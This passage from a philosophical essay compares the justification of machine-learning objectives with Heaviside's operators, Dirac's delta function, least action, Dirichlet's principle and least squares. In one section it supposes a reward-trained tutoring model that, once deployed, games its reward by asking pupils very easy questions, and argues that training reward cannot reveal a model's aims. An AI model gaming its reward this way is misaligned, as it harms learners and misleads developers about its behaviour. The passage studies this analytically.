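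Ravit Dotan's version of the argument uses the "no free lunch" theorems. One of them implies that if every way of labelling unseen photographs as cats or dogs is equally likely, every method will on average get half of them right. Sterkenburg replies that this result assumes a world in which nothing can be learned. Other versions of the theorem avoid that assumption, but they only restate in precise terms that the data aren't enough.

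Still, Sterkenburg accepts much of the conclusion. LeCun's team wanted to misread as few digits as possible, but a tiny change in a parameter usually doesn't change the number of misread digits, so the gradient of that number gives no direction for an update. They minimised a squared error instead, partly because they could compute with it. Sterkenburg leaves open whether this kind of convenience belongs with ethical and social values.

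His criticism has less force against the claim that objectives involve values. For most of his analysis, he treats choosing a loss as part of defining the problem, which comes before any question of how to generalise from data. Defining the problem includes deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. Johnson gives the example of a program that detects people in images. Missing someone matters little if the program controls an office light, but could kill them if it is used in a self-driving car. Choosing an objective that counts all errors equally also involves a judgement about how bad they are.

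### Whether the view forbids too much

If developers had to prove that training finds the best model before they could use an objective, they would have to give up log loss and almost everything else in current use. If they also had to justify induction, they couldn't use any method that learns from data, including the older methods they would fall back on. A hospital that rejects an unexplained model still has to decide which patients to see first, and its existing rule may have no better justification. The strict mathematical version of the view therefore forbids too much. Many objectives succeed without meeting its standard, which is good evidence against it, since the point of demanding a proof was to avoid methods that don't work.

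A similar reply doesn't defeat the moral version. Perhaps few developers have ever justified their objectives to the people affected, but a moral rule can be right even if many people break it. It would count against the rule if nobody could follow it, but developers can follow a modest version. They can say which mistakes the objective treats as worse, explain why, and let the people affected object before the system makes decisions about them. Some researchers want developers of dangerous systems to take a comparable step before training, by presenting a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risks are acceptable.

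The moral demand also applies to fewer cases than the mathematical one. A linguist who trains a model on log loss to study how people write imposes nothing on anyone. The moral demand applies once someone uses the model to make decisions about other people, and it is strongest when those people can't refuse. The epistemic demand applies only to developers who claim more than their model's record shows.

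## The view that an unsettled objective may be used within stated limits

A developer can meet much of the demand for justification by claiming less. On this view, people may use an objective that nobody has fully justified, provided they say where they will use it, how they will check the results and what they will not conclude from it. The English physicist Oliver Heaviside used mathematics in roughly this way in the 1880s and 1890s. His method for solving differential equations gave correct answers well before mathematicians could explain why it worked.

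### Treating a rate of change as a number

Suppose someone connects a one-volt battery to a coil with one unit of resistance and one unit of inductance. The current builds up gradually because a coil opposes changes in current. If *y* is the current after *t* seconds and *y*′ is its rate of change, then *y*′ + *y* = 1. No current flows before the battery is connected, so *y*(0) = 0.

Heaviside wrote *p* for the operation of taking a rate of change, which turns the equation into *py* + *y* = 1. He then handled *p* as if it were a number. That gives (1 + *p*)*y* = 1, so *y* = 1/(1 + *p*), and long division turns this into 1/*p* − 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³ − … To get back to a function of time, he had to decide what 1/*p* meant. Since *p* takes a rate of change, he let 1/*p* undo it by integrating, which means adding up a quantity from time zero onwards. Applied to the constant 1, it gives *t*. Applied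 again it gives *t*²/2, and a third time *t*³/6. The solution is therefore

*y* = *t* − *t*²/2 + *t*³/6 − … = 1 − *e*⁻ᵗ.

This is right. The current reaches 0.63 amps after one second and then approaches 1 amp. McCullough-Benner (2022), in *Applying Unrigorous Mathematics*, works through Heaviside's own treatment of this circuit for any voltage, resistance and inductance.

If the coil already carries one amp at time zero, so that *y*(0) = 1, the current has reached its final value and stays there. The correct solution is then *y* = 1. Heaviside's steps don't use the starting value, so they give 1 − *e*⁻ᵗ again, which wrongly puts the current at zero at the start and at 0.63 amps a second later.

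The operator 1/*p*, which integrates from time zero, undoes *p* only if the function started at zero. For example, *t* + 5 has a rate of change of 1, and integrating that from time zero gives *t*, without the 5. Heaviside mostly avoided this problem by studying circuits in which nothing happened until someone closed a switch. He marked this condition with a bold **1**, which stood for a quantity that is 0 before the switch closes and 1 afterwards.

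Substituting the wrong answer back into the equation would not reveal the error. The rate of change of 1 − *e*⁻ᵗ is *e*⁻ᵗ, and the two add up to 1, as the equation requires. Dead Reckonings' *Heaviside's Operator Calculus* mentions that Heaviside did check his solutions this way, and that the check can't show that a solution is the only one. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the answer with the current at the start.

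Ordinary algebra doesn't help here either. Long division can also turn 1/(1 + *p*) into 1 − *p* + *p*² − … When this series is applied to a constant, every term after the first is zero because a constant doesn't change, so the result is *y* = 1. That is right for the coil that already carries a current but wrong for the other one. If *p* were a number, its size would determine which series to use, but *p* is the operation of taking a rate of change, which has no size.

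### The Royal Society and the dinner

*On Operators in Physical Mathematics. Part I*, by Heaviside, generalised several standard theorems. The Royal Society published it in its *Proceedings* in 1893 and published a second part later that year. In 1894 the mathematician William Burnside advised against publishing the third. The Society's catalogue entry for *Referee's report by William Burnside* records that he criticised the mathematical method and wanted a reference to the "Quaternian professors" removed in case it caused offence. In *Letter from Oliver Heaviside*, Heaviside replied that the idea that his paper wasn't worth printing "cannot be entertained for a moment by the author thereof". He published a modified version of the third part in his book *Electromagnetic Theory*.

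In explaining the mathematicians' complaints, McCullough-Benner and Dead Reckonings both put more weight on Heaviside's use of divergent series, which are sums that never settle on a value, than on his treatment of *p* as a number. Treating *p* as a number was probably not the main complaint, since George Boole and others had done similar things before him. For one type of telegraph line, the current at a certain moment is proportional to 1 + 0.0625 + 0.0176 + 0.0092 + 0.0070 + 0.0071 + 0.0089 + … The terms shrink at first and then grow without limit. Stopping at the smallest term gives an answer within about 0.2 per cent of the true current, but adding six more terms makes it about 19 per cent too high. Heaviside found by trial where to stop. He often had a second series for the same current that did settle on a value, but too slowly to be much use at later times.

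In his best-known defence of unrigorous methods, Heaviside asked whether he should refuse his dinner "because I do not fully understand the process of digestion", and answered that he shouldn't if he was satisfied with the result. He added that a physicist may use such methods if, "by the application of tests", he satisfies himself that the results are accurate.

Heaviside took the condition seriously and, according to Dead Reckonings, checked his steps with exhausting numerical calculations. Sometimes he used a comparison to work out what his symbols meant. For an endlessly long cable with no inductance or leakage, his algebra gave a current that contained √*p*. Since *p* meant taking a rate of change, its square root had no obvious meaning. He also found the current by writing the answer for a finite cable as a Fourier series and letting the cable's length grow without limit. He compared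 the two answers and concluded that √*p* applied to **1** must be 1/√(π*t*). He called this "only one way in a thousand" of getting the result, and offered no proof that the other ways would agree.

The comparison with digestion works well for mistakes that show up quickly. Someone who eats bad fish knows by the next morning, but someone who eats from a lead-glazed plate may feel satisfied for years. Heaviside's tests could expose mistakes quickly, because a wrong formula for a current disagrees with a calculation or measurement as soon as anyone compares them.

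### What the mathematicians found later

The mathematician Thomas Bromwich, who admired Heaviside's method, gave it a rigorous basis in 1916. The modern version uses the Laplace transform, which multiplies a function of time by *e*⁻ˢᵗ and adds up the result over all times from *t* = 0 onward, which gives a function of *s*. The transform of the constant 1 is 1/*s*, and that of *e*⁻ᵗ is 1/(*s* + 1). If *Y* is the transform of *y*, then the transform of *y*′ is *sY* − *y*(0).

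The equation for the coil becomes *sY* − *y*(0) + *Y* = 1/*s*. If *y*(0) = 0, then *Y* = 1/(*s*(*s* + 1)) = 1/*s* − 1/(*s* + 1), so *y* = 1 − *e*⁻ᵗ. If *y*(0) = 1, then *Y* = 1/*s*, so *y* = 1. Both answers are right because the algebra now includes the starting value, whereas Heaviside had to remember to choose circuits in which it was zero.

Bromwich kept using Heaviside's operators for everyday work and reserved his own integrals for persuading pure mathematicians. Heaviside was not grateful for the help and told him to "let the wooden headed rigorists go hang". Harold Jeffreys, who harshly criticised Heaviside's lack of rigour, wrote in 1927 that the operators often gave the answer in one page when ordinary methods took five, and with less risk of a mistake.

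### Restricted inference

The Laplace transform explains why Heaviside's answers were correct, but in 1893 neither he nor his critics knew that the transform could be used to show this. The philosopher Kevin Davey offers a reason why Heaviside could still reasonably trust his answers. In *Is Mathematical Rigor Necessary In Physics?* (2001), he argues that physicists may use concepts that nobody has properly defined, so long as they restrict the kinds of mathematical argument in which they use them.

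This is unlike ordinary mathematics, where anyone who accepts the premises must accept everything that validly follows from them. Davey (2003), in *Problems in Applying Mathematics*, denies that knowledge in physics generally works this way. A physicist can know several things and still be wrong to accept a conclusion she validly derives from them. Newton's early followers, whom Berkeley criticised, kept to a restriction of this kind. They divided by *o* in one step and dropped it in another, but never did both at once.

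The delta function, which Paul Dirac made famous in his 1930 textbook on quantum mechanics, is an especially clear case. Dirac wanted a function of *x* that is zero everywhere except at *x* = 0, but has an area of 1 under it. No ordinary function meets both requirements, because a single point has no width and adds no area, so the total area would be 0 instead of 1.

A tall, thin rectangle comes close to what Dirac wanted. One centred on zero, with a width of 0.1 and a height of 10, has an area of 1. If we multiply it by *x*² + 3, the area becomes 3.0008. With a rectangle of width 0.01 and height 100, it becomes 3.000008. The thinner the rectangle, the closer the area gets to 3, which is the value of *x*² + 3 at zero. So inside an integral, the delta function picks out the value of another function at one point, which physicists often need to do. But if we square the rectangles, their areas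 become 10 and 100, and they keep growing as the rectangles get thinner.

Dirac's rule was to use the delta function only as a factor in an expression that would eventually be integrated, and only where no inconsistency could arise. This blocks the derivation of 0 = 1, which depends on treating the delta function as an ordinary function with a value at each point. In the 1940s, Laurent Schwartz developed the theory of distributions, which built Dirac's restriction into the definition of the delta function as the operation that takes a smooth function and returns its value at zero.

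Heaviside had needed something similar. The rate of change of his **1** is zero except at the instant the switch closes. If he had treated it as zero throughout, integrating it would have given zero instead of the **1**. He told his readers to reason in the way that recovers the **1**, and said they would have to remember this "sometimes".

McCullough-Benner applies Davey's idea to explain why Heaviside succeeded. Heaviside treated *p* and 1/*p* as inverses only for quantities that started at zero, and he used the strange rate of change of **1** only in the algebra, before converting his expressions back into functions of time. Within these limits, his method gave definite numbers that he could check against known results and his understanding of circuits. He worked out other restrictions as he went along. For instance, he changed the order of operations when convenient, while admitting that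 this wouldn't always work, and wrote that "reservations should be learnt by experience".

McCullough-Benner thinks it can be reasonable to use a doubtful method freely to find candidate answers, as long as people accept only the answers they have checked. McCullough-Benner therefore rejects the philosopher Mark Wilson's suggestion that Heaviside was simply lucky.

Luck could still affect which methods people remember. In *That Damned Equation*, Blum, Rickles and Thébault (2026) call informal methods that mathematicians later made precise, such as Dirac's, "rigorous magic". They suggest that the success looks magical partly because people ignore the methods that nobody has made precise. They study the Wheeler–DeWitt equation, which physicists proposed in the 1960s as a basis for a quantum theory of gravity. It still has no clear mathematical meaning, and experiments that could test it are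 probably out of reach. Physicists can restrict how they reason with it, but they can't compare its results with measurements as Heaviside could.

Blum and colleagues argue that physicists have their own standard of rigour, which is whether a concept is clear enough to think and calculate with, so they don't think physicists should wait for mathematicians. But their warning still matters for anyone who cites Heaviside in defence of an unexplained method. His example shows that careful people can use such a method successfully, but it is little evidence of how often they do.

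### Using a loss without reading it as a goal

Restricted inference applies naturally to machine learning. Lowering a model's loss or raising its reward during training doesn't show that the finished model is trying to do either, or to do what the developer had in mind when she chose the objective.

Suppose a developer trains a tutoring model and rewards it whenever the pupil gets the next question right. The training questions come from a fixed list, so the model can earn more reward only by explaining the material better. The resulting model might explain things well in any situation, or it might do whatever makes correct answers more likely. Both kinds of model earn the same reward in training, so the developer can't use the rewards to tell which one training has produced. After release, the tutor also chooses the questions. The first kind of model would continue to explain the material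 well, while the second would start asking very easy questions.

Some AI alignment researchers object to calling a loss "aligned" with a goal because they find the phrase ambiguous. A loss aligned with good tutoring might be one that only a good tutor can minimise, or one that reliably produces a good tutor when people train a model on it. A developer could be right that only a good tutor can minimise the loss and still get a bad tutor from training. These researchers would rather the developer said how she wants the model to behave, and then separately why she expects this loss to produce such a model.

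Other researchers reply that reasoning from the loss is often useful. If a bad behaviour raises the loss during training, further updates will tend to remove it, so developers should ask which bad behaviours their loss would penalise. A low loss across many varied situations is some reason to expect a low loss in new ones. People can also predict a language model's output fairly well by asking what the best guess at the next word would be, given the model's knowledge. It also helps to distinguish a reward that favours the wrong behaviour from a sensible reward that still produced a model with the wrong aims, since rewriting the reward may fix only the first problem.

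I would not read these replies as a reason to drop the restriction.

Optimisation objectives support inferences about what a model will do, which developers can test by trying the model on new inputs. Inferences about what the model is trying to do are harder to test, because models with different aims can behave identically on every input anyone has tried. A developer can reasonably use the loss to predict behaviour in situations like those in training, but she needs separate evidence for any claim about the model's aims.

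### Agreeing on a practice without agreeing on the reasons

People who use an objective together don't all need the same reasons for it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases in which people settle on a decision while disagreeing about the theory behind it. In one of his examples, people can all support a law protecting endangered species even though some value species for their own sake, some care about stable ecosystems, and some hope that obscure plants and animals will yield new medicines.

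Members of a team may agree to train a language model on log loss for different reasons. One engineer believes that predicting text well requires understanding it. Another doubts this but likes the proof that log loss rewards honest probabilities. A third only knows that earlier models with lower loss made better assistants. They can also agree on which tests the model has to pass before release without settling their argument, and they might never start if they had to settle it first.

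The agreement lasts until their reasons support different decisions. Suppose a change to the training data lowers the loss mainly because the model memorises people's names and addresses. The engineer who equates lower loss with understanding may welcome the change, while the one who wants a better assistant sees a privacy risk and no benefit. They then have to discuss what the loss is for. Sunstein accepts that people sometimes need to argue about deeper principles, and that an agreement can be unjust even if everyone who made it was content. This agreement may be unjust to the people whose addresses are in the data, since they had no part in it.

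### The proposed limits

People who defend this middle position rely on four limits. One is an independent check, meaning a test of the results that doesn't use the objective or anything derived from it. Heaviside could compare his answers with solutions he had reached by Fourier's methods. For a model trained on log loss, a lower loss on new text is a useful check against memorisation, but it uses the same measure as the training. An exam that people set and mark is more independent.

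Users should also keep to a bounded domain, the cases in which they have reason to trust the tool. Heaviside's domain was circuits that started with no current. A developer can list the languages, tasks and kinds of user she has tested, and treat everything else as unknown.

Restricted inference limits the conclusions people draw, even inside that domain. For example, a developer may report that a model's reward rose on customer-service questions without concluding that the model cares about customers.

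Finally, users should withdraw a conclusion when a check fails and change the limits when they learn more. Once the Laplace transform gave mathematicians a rigorous method, Bromwich suggested using Heaviside's operators only for results that people could also derive with that method. McCullough-Benner thinks this was the better policy by then, although Heaviside's looser one had been reasonable before such a method existed.

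Readiness to revise is worth much less when mistakes do serious harm. Heaviside could learn the limits of his methods by experience because a wrong formula usually wasted only a little time and paper. If a hospital learns the limits of a diagnostic model this way, the model's mistakes harm patients. In such cases, the domain has to be narrower at the start, and the checks have to be done before use.

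### Whether the limits last

Critics can object that people stop observing limits once a tool succeeds. Heaviside's notation shows how this can happen. The bold **1** was a reminder that everything started from zero, but he usually left it out, and Dead Reckonings remarks that anyone with the knack easily gets into the same habit. Without the **1**, a formula that holds only for a circuit with no initial current looks as if it holds for every circuit. Heaviside knew about this restriction, but a student who learned the formulas from his book might miss it.

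He also refused to say exactly when people could use his expansion theorem, a shortcut for turning expressions in *p* into functions of time. He thought they would learn this better from practice. The theorem uses the values of *p* that make a certain expression zero. If two of these values coincide, the formula divides by zero, which is at least an obvious failure. Limits that exist only in an expert's judgement are hard to pass on, and others can't easily tell when the expert has exceeded them.

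The limits on using a reward model's score could disappear just as gradually. Suppose a team first uses the score to choose between drafts of short answers, after checking that people agree with its choices. It works well, so they use it for long answers too, and then to decide which version of their model to release. A year later, the company's reports call the score "user satisfaction". Nobody decided to abandon the original limits, and each new use seemed a small step from the one before.

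Defenders of the middle view can answer that limits should move as evidence accumulates. Heaviside worked out √*p* for one idealised cable and then used it much more widely. Later mathematicians confirmed that he was right, and he would have solved far fewer problems if he had stayed with the first cable. Extending a tool is justified when people have tested it in the new setting, but being used to it is not enough.

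It is easier to tell whether a limit has been respected when the limit is explicit. Dirac's rule is a good model because anyone who reads a finished calculation can see whether a delta function is left outside an integral. An instruction to use a reward score "with care" gives a reader nothing specific to check. Before she knows how well the score performs, a developer could write down what she will use it for and which test would justify the next use. She could also ask someone who doesn't profit from the result to run the test. These steps don't force a company to hold back a successful product. If the company stands to gain a lot from ignoring its own limits, its promise to respect them gives little assurance unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

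## Minimum principles kept before anyone could justify them

Heaviside's operators were a way of solving equations. People used three other tools before they could justify them, and these look more like training objectives because each finds an answer by making some quantity as small as possible. The principle of least action gives the path of a moving body, Dirichlet's principle gives the steady temperatures of a heated plate, and the method of least squares gives one estimate from several conflicting measurements.

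### The quickest path for light

The French mathematician Pierre de Fermat proposed in 1662 that light bends when it enters water because it follows the path that takes the least time. Suppose light travels from a point one metre above a pool to a point one metre below the surface and two metres further along, and moves at three-quarters of its air speed in the water. If one unit is the time light needs to cross a metre of air, a straight line takes 3.300 units. A path that crosses the surface 1.27 metres along instead of 1 metre spends longer in the air and takes 3.267 units, the shortest time possible. The sines of the ray's angles to the vertical in air and water are then in the ratio 4 to 3, like the speeds. This is the law of refraction, which anyone can test with a tank of water.

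René Descartes had already published the same law, but he assumed that light passes more easily through dense materials. In *Fermat a C. de la Chambre*, a letter of January 1662, Fermat complains that Descartes never proved his principle and relied on a comparison, a poor basis for a proof. Fermat had expected a different law and was surprised to get the same one.

Claude Clerselier, who edited Descartes's letters, replied that May with the objections a loyal follower of Descartes might raise. He said the principle that nature takes the shortest and simplest path was moral, not physical, and could not cause anything, because otherwise nature would have to have knowledge. Fermat answered that he had never claimed to be in nature's confidence, and that he would give up the physics if Clerselier left him his geometry problem.

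Clerselier was right that a rule for finding a path is not a cause of the path. But Fermat's rule also had a physical consequence, because it required light to travel more slowly in water than in air, and Descartes's account did not. Both predicted the same angles, so measuring the angles couldn't decide between them. Léon Foucault compared the speeds in 1850 and found that light is slower in water.

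### Maupertuis's thrifty nature

In 1744 Pierre Louis Maupertuis, another French mathematician, extended Fermat's idea to moving bodies. He multiplied a body's mass by its speed and the distance it travels, called the result the action, and claimed that nature uses as little of it as possible. If no force acts on a body, its speed stays constant, so the path of least action is the shortest one, a straight line.

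Maupertuis thought nature's economy of action showed the wisdom of the Creator, and he applied the idea even to the growth of plants. His evidence was that the laws of motion he derived from it matched those already observed. That agreement was a reason to trust the derivations, but it was much weaker evidence that God had made nature economical, especially as Maupertuis changed the definition of action from one problem to another.

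Gray (2009), in *Principle of least action*, also points out that reversing the sign in the definition of action leaves the equations of motion unchanged but turns the principle into one of greatest action. The same motions could then be used to argue that nature is extravagant rather than economical.

Leonhard Euler gave the principle an exact mathematical form, also in 1744, and Joseph-Louis Lagrange generalised it over the following decades. In their version, a body moving between two points follows a path for which the action is stationary, meaning that a small change to the path at the same energy makes almost no difference to the action. Euler still wrote about a wise Creator, but Lagrange's treatment was purely mathematical. The justification for the principle was now its connection with the ordinary equations of motion, which people had tested in other ways.

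Physicists today mostly use the version that William Rowan Hamilton published in 1834. Hamilton fixed the travel time instead of the energy. His action is the body's kinetic energy minus its potential energy, added up over the whole journey.

A one-kilogram ball is thrown straight up and lands two seconds later. With gravity at 10 metres per second squared, Newton's laws give a peak height of 5 metres. We can test Hamilton's principle by comparing this flight with others that also last two seconds but have different peak heights, with the ball's height following a parabola in time. The action is −33.3 joule-seconds for a peak of 5 metres, −32 for a peak of 4 or 6, and 0 for a peak of 10 or for a ball that never leaves the ground. The action is smallest for the real flight. It is also stationary there, because changing the peak by a metre adds 1.33 to the action, while changing it by 10 centimetres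 adds only 0.013.

### When the action is not least

The real path doesn't always have the least action. For example, suppose a one-kilogram weight on a spring takes two seconds to swing back and forth once. If nobody disturbs it, it stays at rest in the middle, where its kinetic and potential energy are both zero, so the action is zero too.

In an imaginary alternative to staying at rest, the weight moves 10 centimetres to one side and comes back, following half of a sine wave. If this takes half a second, the weight moves fast enough that its kinetic energy averages 0.099 joules, while its potential energy averages 0.025, so the action is 0.037 joule-seconds. If it takes one second, the two averages are equal and the action is zero, the same as for staying at rest. If it takes a second and a half, the weight moves so slowly that its kinetic energy averages only 0.011 joules, and the action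 is −0.021 joule-seconds, which is less than for the real motion.

Staying at rest for a second and a half doesn't have the greatest action either. If the weight moves 10 centimetres to one side and then 10 centimetres to the other in that time, it has to move fast again, and the action is +0.029. So the real motion is a saddle point, like a mountain pass, which is the lowest point in one direction and the highest in another.

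Moriconi (2021), in *Condition for minimal Harmonic Oscillator Action*, uses ordinary calculus to prove that the action of a harmonic oscillator is guaranteed to be a minimum only over times shorter than half a period. This holds for every real motion, not only for staying at rest. Over longer times the action is no longer a minimum, but it is still stationary, so Hamilton's principle still gives the right motion.

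The mistake lasted a long time. Adrien-Marie Legendre thought he had found a test that would tell a minimum from other stationary values, but his condition was necessary, not sufficient. Carl Gustav Jacobi later identified what was missing. Lagrange had written that the action could be a maximum, and Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, admit they once made the same error in print. They show that it can never be a maximum, because adding small, rapid wiggles to a path always raises the action.

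Jacobi's condition is easiest to picture on a globe. The shortest path from the north pole to any other point runs along a great circle. A path that continues past the south pole is no longer the shortest, because going round the other side is shorter. Gray and Taylor imagine a rubber band stretched along the longer path on a slippery globe. The band springs back if someone plucks a short stretch, but if someone pulls the whole band sideways, it slides round to the shorter side.

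For the spring, the south pole corresponds to half a period, when weights that left the middle at the same moment with different speeds all return there together. *The Maslov correction in the semiclassical Feynman integral* compares this to light spreading from one focus of an elliptical mirror and meeting at the other. The point where neighbouring paths from the same start first meet again is called the kinetic focus. *When action is not least for systems with action-dependent Lagrangians* (2022) explains that, for systems that conserve energy, the action is a minimum before the kinetic focus and a saddle point beyond it.

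The limit varies from system to system. If the restoring force grows with the cube of the displacement, a weight that starts from the middle reaches the focus after about 0.65 half-periods. In Gray and Taylor's example, a star passing back and forth through a thin galaxy reaches it after 1.33 half-periods. A ball thrown in uniform gravity never reaches a focus, so its action is a minimum however long it flies. Someone who had tested the principle only on thrown balls would have had no reason to doubt that the action is always a minimum.

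### Feynman's explanation

Richard Feynman recalls in *A special lecture* that he first heard of the principle of least action from his high-school physics teacher, Mr Bader. In the 1940s, building on work by Paul Dirac, Feynman found an explanation of why the principle works.

In Feynman's version of quantum mechanics, every possible path between two points contributes to the probability that a particle gets from one to the other. Each contribution is like an arrow of fixed length whose direction depends on the path's action. When the action changes by half of Planck's constant, about 3.3 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, the arrow makes half a turn. The arrows from neighbouring paths add up to almost nothing if they point in all directions, and to a large total if they point the same way.

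If an imaginary flight of the one-kilogram ball peaks at 6 metres, raising the peak by about 10⁻³⁴ metres is enough to reverse its arrow, so the arrows of the flights around it cancel almost perfectly. Close to the real peak of 5 metres, the action hardly changes, and reversing the arrow takes a shift of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres. The arrows therefore point roughly the same way across a far wider band of flights, and these flights contribute nearly all of the total.

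This answers Clerselier, because the ball doesn't have to compare paths or know where it is going. It also explains why being stationary is enough, since arrows line up near a saddle point just as they do near a minimum.

nLab's *principle of extremal action* calls the argument somewhat heuristic and says that paths near the stationary one dominate at least under some conditions. Gray adds that nothing in classical physics required such a principle in advance, and that quantum mechanics can itself start from an action principle as a postulate. Feynman explained the classical rule by a deeper one, which physicists accept because its predictions agree with experiment.

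The principle also covers fewer systems than Maupertuis thought. Gray notes that its usual form doesn't apply to a wheel that rolls without slipping, or to most systems that lose energy through friction. The standard equations for viscous fluids such as water don't come from a principle of this kind either, according to the blog post *Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles*. The post was replying to Gwern Branwen, who had argued that AI systems could predict all sorts of natural processes by treating them as trying to minimise something, and gave a river flowing downhill as an example. Someone may still predict a river's course quite well by supposing that it seeks low ground, as Friedman did with leaves and sunlight, but the success of least action in mechanics doesn't guarantee that this will work.

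### Dirichlet's principle

In mechanics, the real path existed whether or not its action was the least. Mathematicians used Dirichlet's principle to prove that a solution existed, so a mistake about minima was much more serious there.

Suppose someone holds the edge of a thin metal plate at fixed temperatures, hot in some places and cold in others, until the temperatures inside stop changing. The temperature at each point inside the plate is then the average of the temperatures on any circle centred on it that lies within the plate. A function with this property is called harmonic. Finding a harmonic function that matches given values on the edge is called the Dirichlet problem, after the German mathematician Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet.

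If *u* is the temperature, and *u*ₓ and *u*ᵧ are its slopes in two perpendicular directions, the quantity to minimise is

*D*(*u*) = ∬ (*u*ₓ² + *u*ᵧ²) d*x* d*y*,

taken over the whole plate. Dirichlet's principle says that, among all functions with the right values on the edge, the one that makes *D* smallest is harmonic and so solves the problem.

A rod one metre long, with its ends at 0 and 1 degree, shows why this is plausible. If the temperature rises evenly, the slope is 1 everywhere and the integral of its square is 1. If the slope is 0.5 along the first half of the rod and 1.5 along the second, the integral is 1.25. The uneven slope gives a larger integral because, after squaring, the steep half adds more than the gentle half takes away. The even rise is also the temperature distribution that a real rod settles into.

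Bernhard Riemann named the principle after Dirichlet, whose lectures he had attended, and relied on it in the 1850s for some of his most important work. He needed to know that certain functions existed on complicated surfaces where nobody could write down a formula for them. He argued that *D* is a sum of squares and can never be negative, so there must be a limit below which it cannot go. He took for granted that some function reaches this limit.

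That last step doesn't follow. The numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are all greater than zero and come arbitrarily close to it, but none of them is the smallest.

### Weierstrass's counterexample

Karl Weierstrass published the objection in 1870, with an example. He considered curves *y* that run from *x* = −1 to *x* = 1, with different fixed heights at the two ends and a slope that changes continuously. The quantity to minimise was

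∫ *x*² (*y*′)² d*x*, from −1 to 1.

Suppose the curve has to rise from 0 to 1. Because of the factor *x*², a steep slope near *x* = 0 adds very little to the integral, so concentrating the rise there makes the integral smaller. If the curve is flat except for a straight ramp from −*w* to *w*, the integral is *w*/6. That is 0.167 for a ramp across the whole width, 0.0167 when *w* is 0.1, and 0.000167 when *w* is 0.001. The ramps have corners, which Weierstrass's conditions don't allow, but he used smooth curves that behave in the same way.

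The integral can therefore get arbitrarily close to zero, but it can't equal zero. If it did, the slope would be zero everywhere except perhaps at *x* = 0, and because the slope changes continuously, it would be zero there too. The curve would then be flat and couldn't go from 0 to 1.

Weierstrass had changed the integral, so his example showed only that Riemann had an inadequate reason for believing Dirichlet's principle, not that the principle was false. Riemann had died in 1866. According to the mathematician Felix Klein, Weierstrass said that Riemann had accepted the criticism but insisted that his existence theorems were still right.

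Other mathematicians soon confirmed many of those theorems without the principle. Hermann Schwarz, for example, solved the problem on a region made of two overlapping discs without assuming that a minimum exists. A formula gives the solution on a single disc, so he started with the first disc, guessing the values on the part of its edge that lies inside the second. He used the result to improve the edge values of the second disc, solved the problem there, and went back to the first. Repeating these steps produces answers that converge to a solution for the whole region.

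### What the principle cannot do

Friedrich Prym showed in 1871 that Dirichlet's principle can fail even when the problem has a solution. Jacques Hadamard gave a simpler example of the same difficulty in 1906. He took a disc and gave its edge the temperature

sin(1!θ)/1² + sin(2!θ)/2² + sin(3!θ)/3² + …,

where θ is the angle round the edge, and *n*! is the product of the whole numbers up to *n*. The waves get rapidly finer, but also lower. Their heights add up to about 1.64, so the edge temperature is finite and changes continuously, and a harmonic function that matches it exists.

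But fine waves have steep slopes, and the *n*th wave adds π*n*!/*n*⁴ to *D*. Without the factor π, the contributions are 0.07 for the third wave, 0.19 for the fifth, 2.1 for the seventh and 363 for the tenth. They keep growing, so *D* is infinite. *D* is also infinite for every other function with the same edge values, so minimising it cannot identify the correct temperature, even though that temperature exists.

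Around 1900, David Hilbert proved that the minimum Riemann had assumed in Dirichlet's principle exists under certain conditions. He restricted the shape of the region, the values on its edge and the functions he allowed.

The modern form of the argument starts from two functions, *u* and *v*, that match the edge and whose values of *D* are both within 0.01 of the lower limit. Their average also matches the edge, so its *D* can't be below the limit. A short calculation gives

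*D*((*u* − *v*)/2) = ½*D*(*u*) + ½*D*(*v*) − *D*((*u* + *v*)/2),

and the right-hand side is at most 0.01. So *u* and *v* have nearly the same slopes over most of the plate. Since they also agree on the edge, their values must be close too, at least on average. As *D* gets nearer to its limit, the functions therefore close in on a single one. The rest of the proof shows that this function is smooth and fits the edge, and for that the conditions are essential. Weierstrass's ramps close in on something too, but it is a sudden jump from 0 to 1, which is not one of the curves he allowed.

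The conditions on the region matter even for Dirichlet's own integral, as Stanisław Zaremba showed in 1911. Suppose a disc of radius 1 must be at 0 degrees along its edge and 1 degree at its centre point. One candidate is a temperature of 1 degree on a tiny disc around the centre, falling with the logarithm of the distance outside it. If the tiny disc has a radius of 0.01, *D* is 1.36; if the radius is one millionth, *D* is 0.45. *D* keeps falling towards zero as the tiny disc shrinks, but no allowed function reaches zero. Physically, heating a single point of no width can't keep the plate warm.

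### Legendre's convenient squares

Least squares began as a way of dealing with measurements that don't agree. Legendre published it in 1805 in a book on the orbits of comets. An astronomer may have dozens of observations of a comet and only a few unknown numbers describing its orbit. Because every observation contains some error, no orbit fits them all exactly. Legendre chose the orbit that minimises the sum of the squares of the discrepancies, which are now called residuals.

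For repeated measurements of a single quantity, this rule gives the mean. If four people measure a table and get 9, 10, 10 and 11 decimetres, the mean is 10 and the squared residuals add up to 2. An estimate of 10.5 would give a total of 3.

Legendre's reasons for using least squares were mainly practical. In a translation quoted by Sheynin (2014) in *C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares*, he says that no principle is "more exact, or easier to apply", and that least squares creates a kind of equilibrium among the errors which keeps the extreme ones from dominating. The method is easy to apply because the derivative of a square is linear, so finding the minimum only requires solving as many linear equations as there are unknowns. The errors do balance in the case of a mean, since the residuals from it always add up to zero.

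Legendre's claim that the largest errors should lie within the narrowest possible limits is more doubtful. Sheynin (2014) points out in *Addenda to the Paper C.F. Gauss and the Method of Least Squares* that least squares doesn't achieve this. Minimising the largest residual does achieve it.

Carl Friedrich Gauss then announced in 1809 that he had used the method since 1795, which deeply offended Legendre. Stigler (1981), in *Gauss and the Invention of Least Squares*, argues, though not conclusively, that Gauss probably had it well before Legendre but failed to communicate it to his contemporaries. Sheynin, a fierce partisan of Gauss, replies that Gauss had told several of them about it. Whoever was first, Gauss tried to derive the method from a theory of errors, which Legendre had not attempted.

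### Gauss's first derivation

Astronomers had long averaged repeated measurements, and Gauss began his derivation by taking it as an axiom that the mean is the most probable value of the measured quantity, or very close to it. He then asked how probable errors of different sizes would have to be for this to hold.

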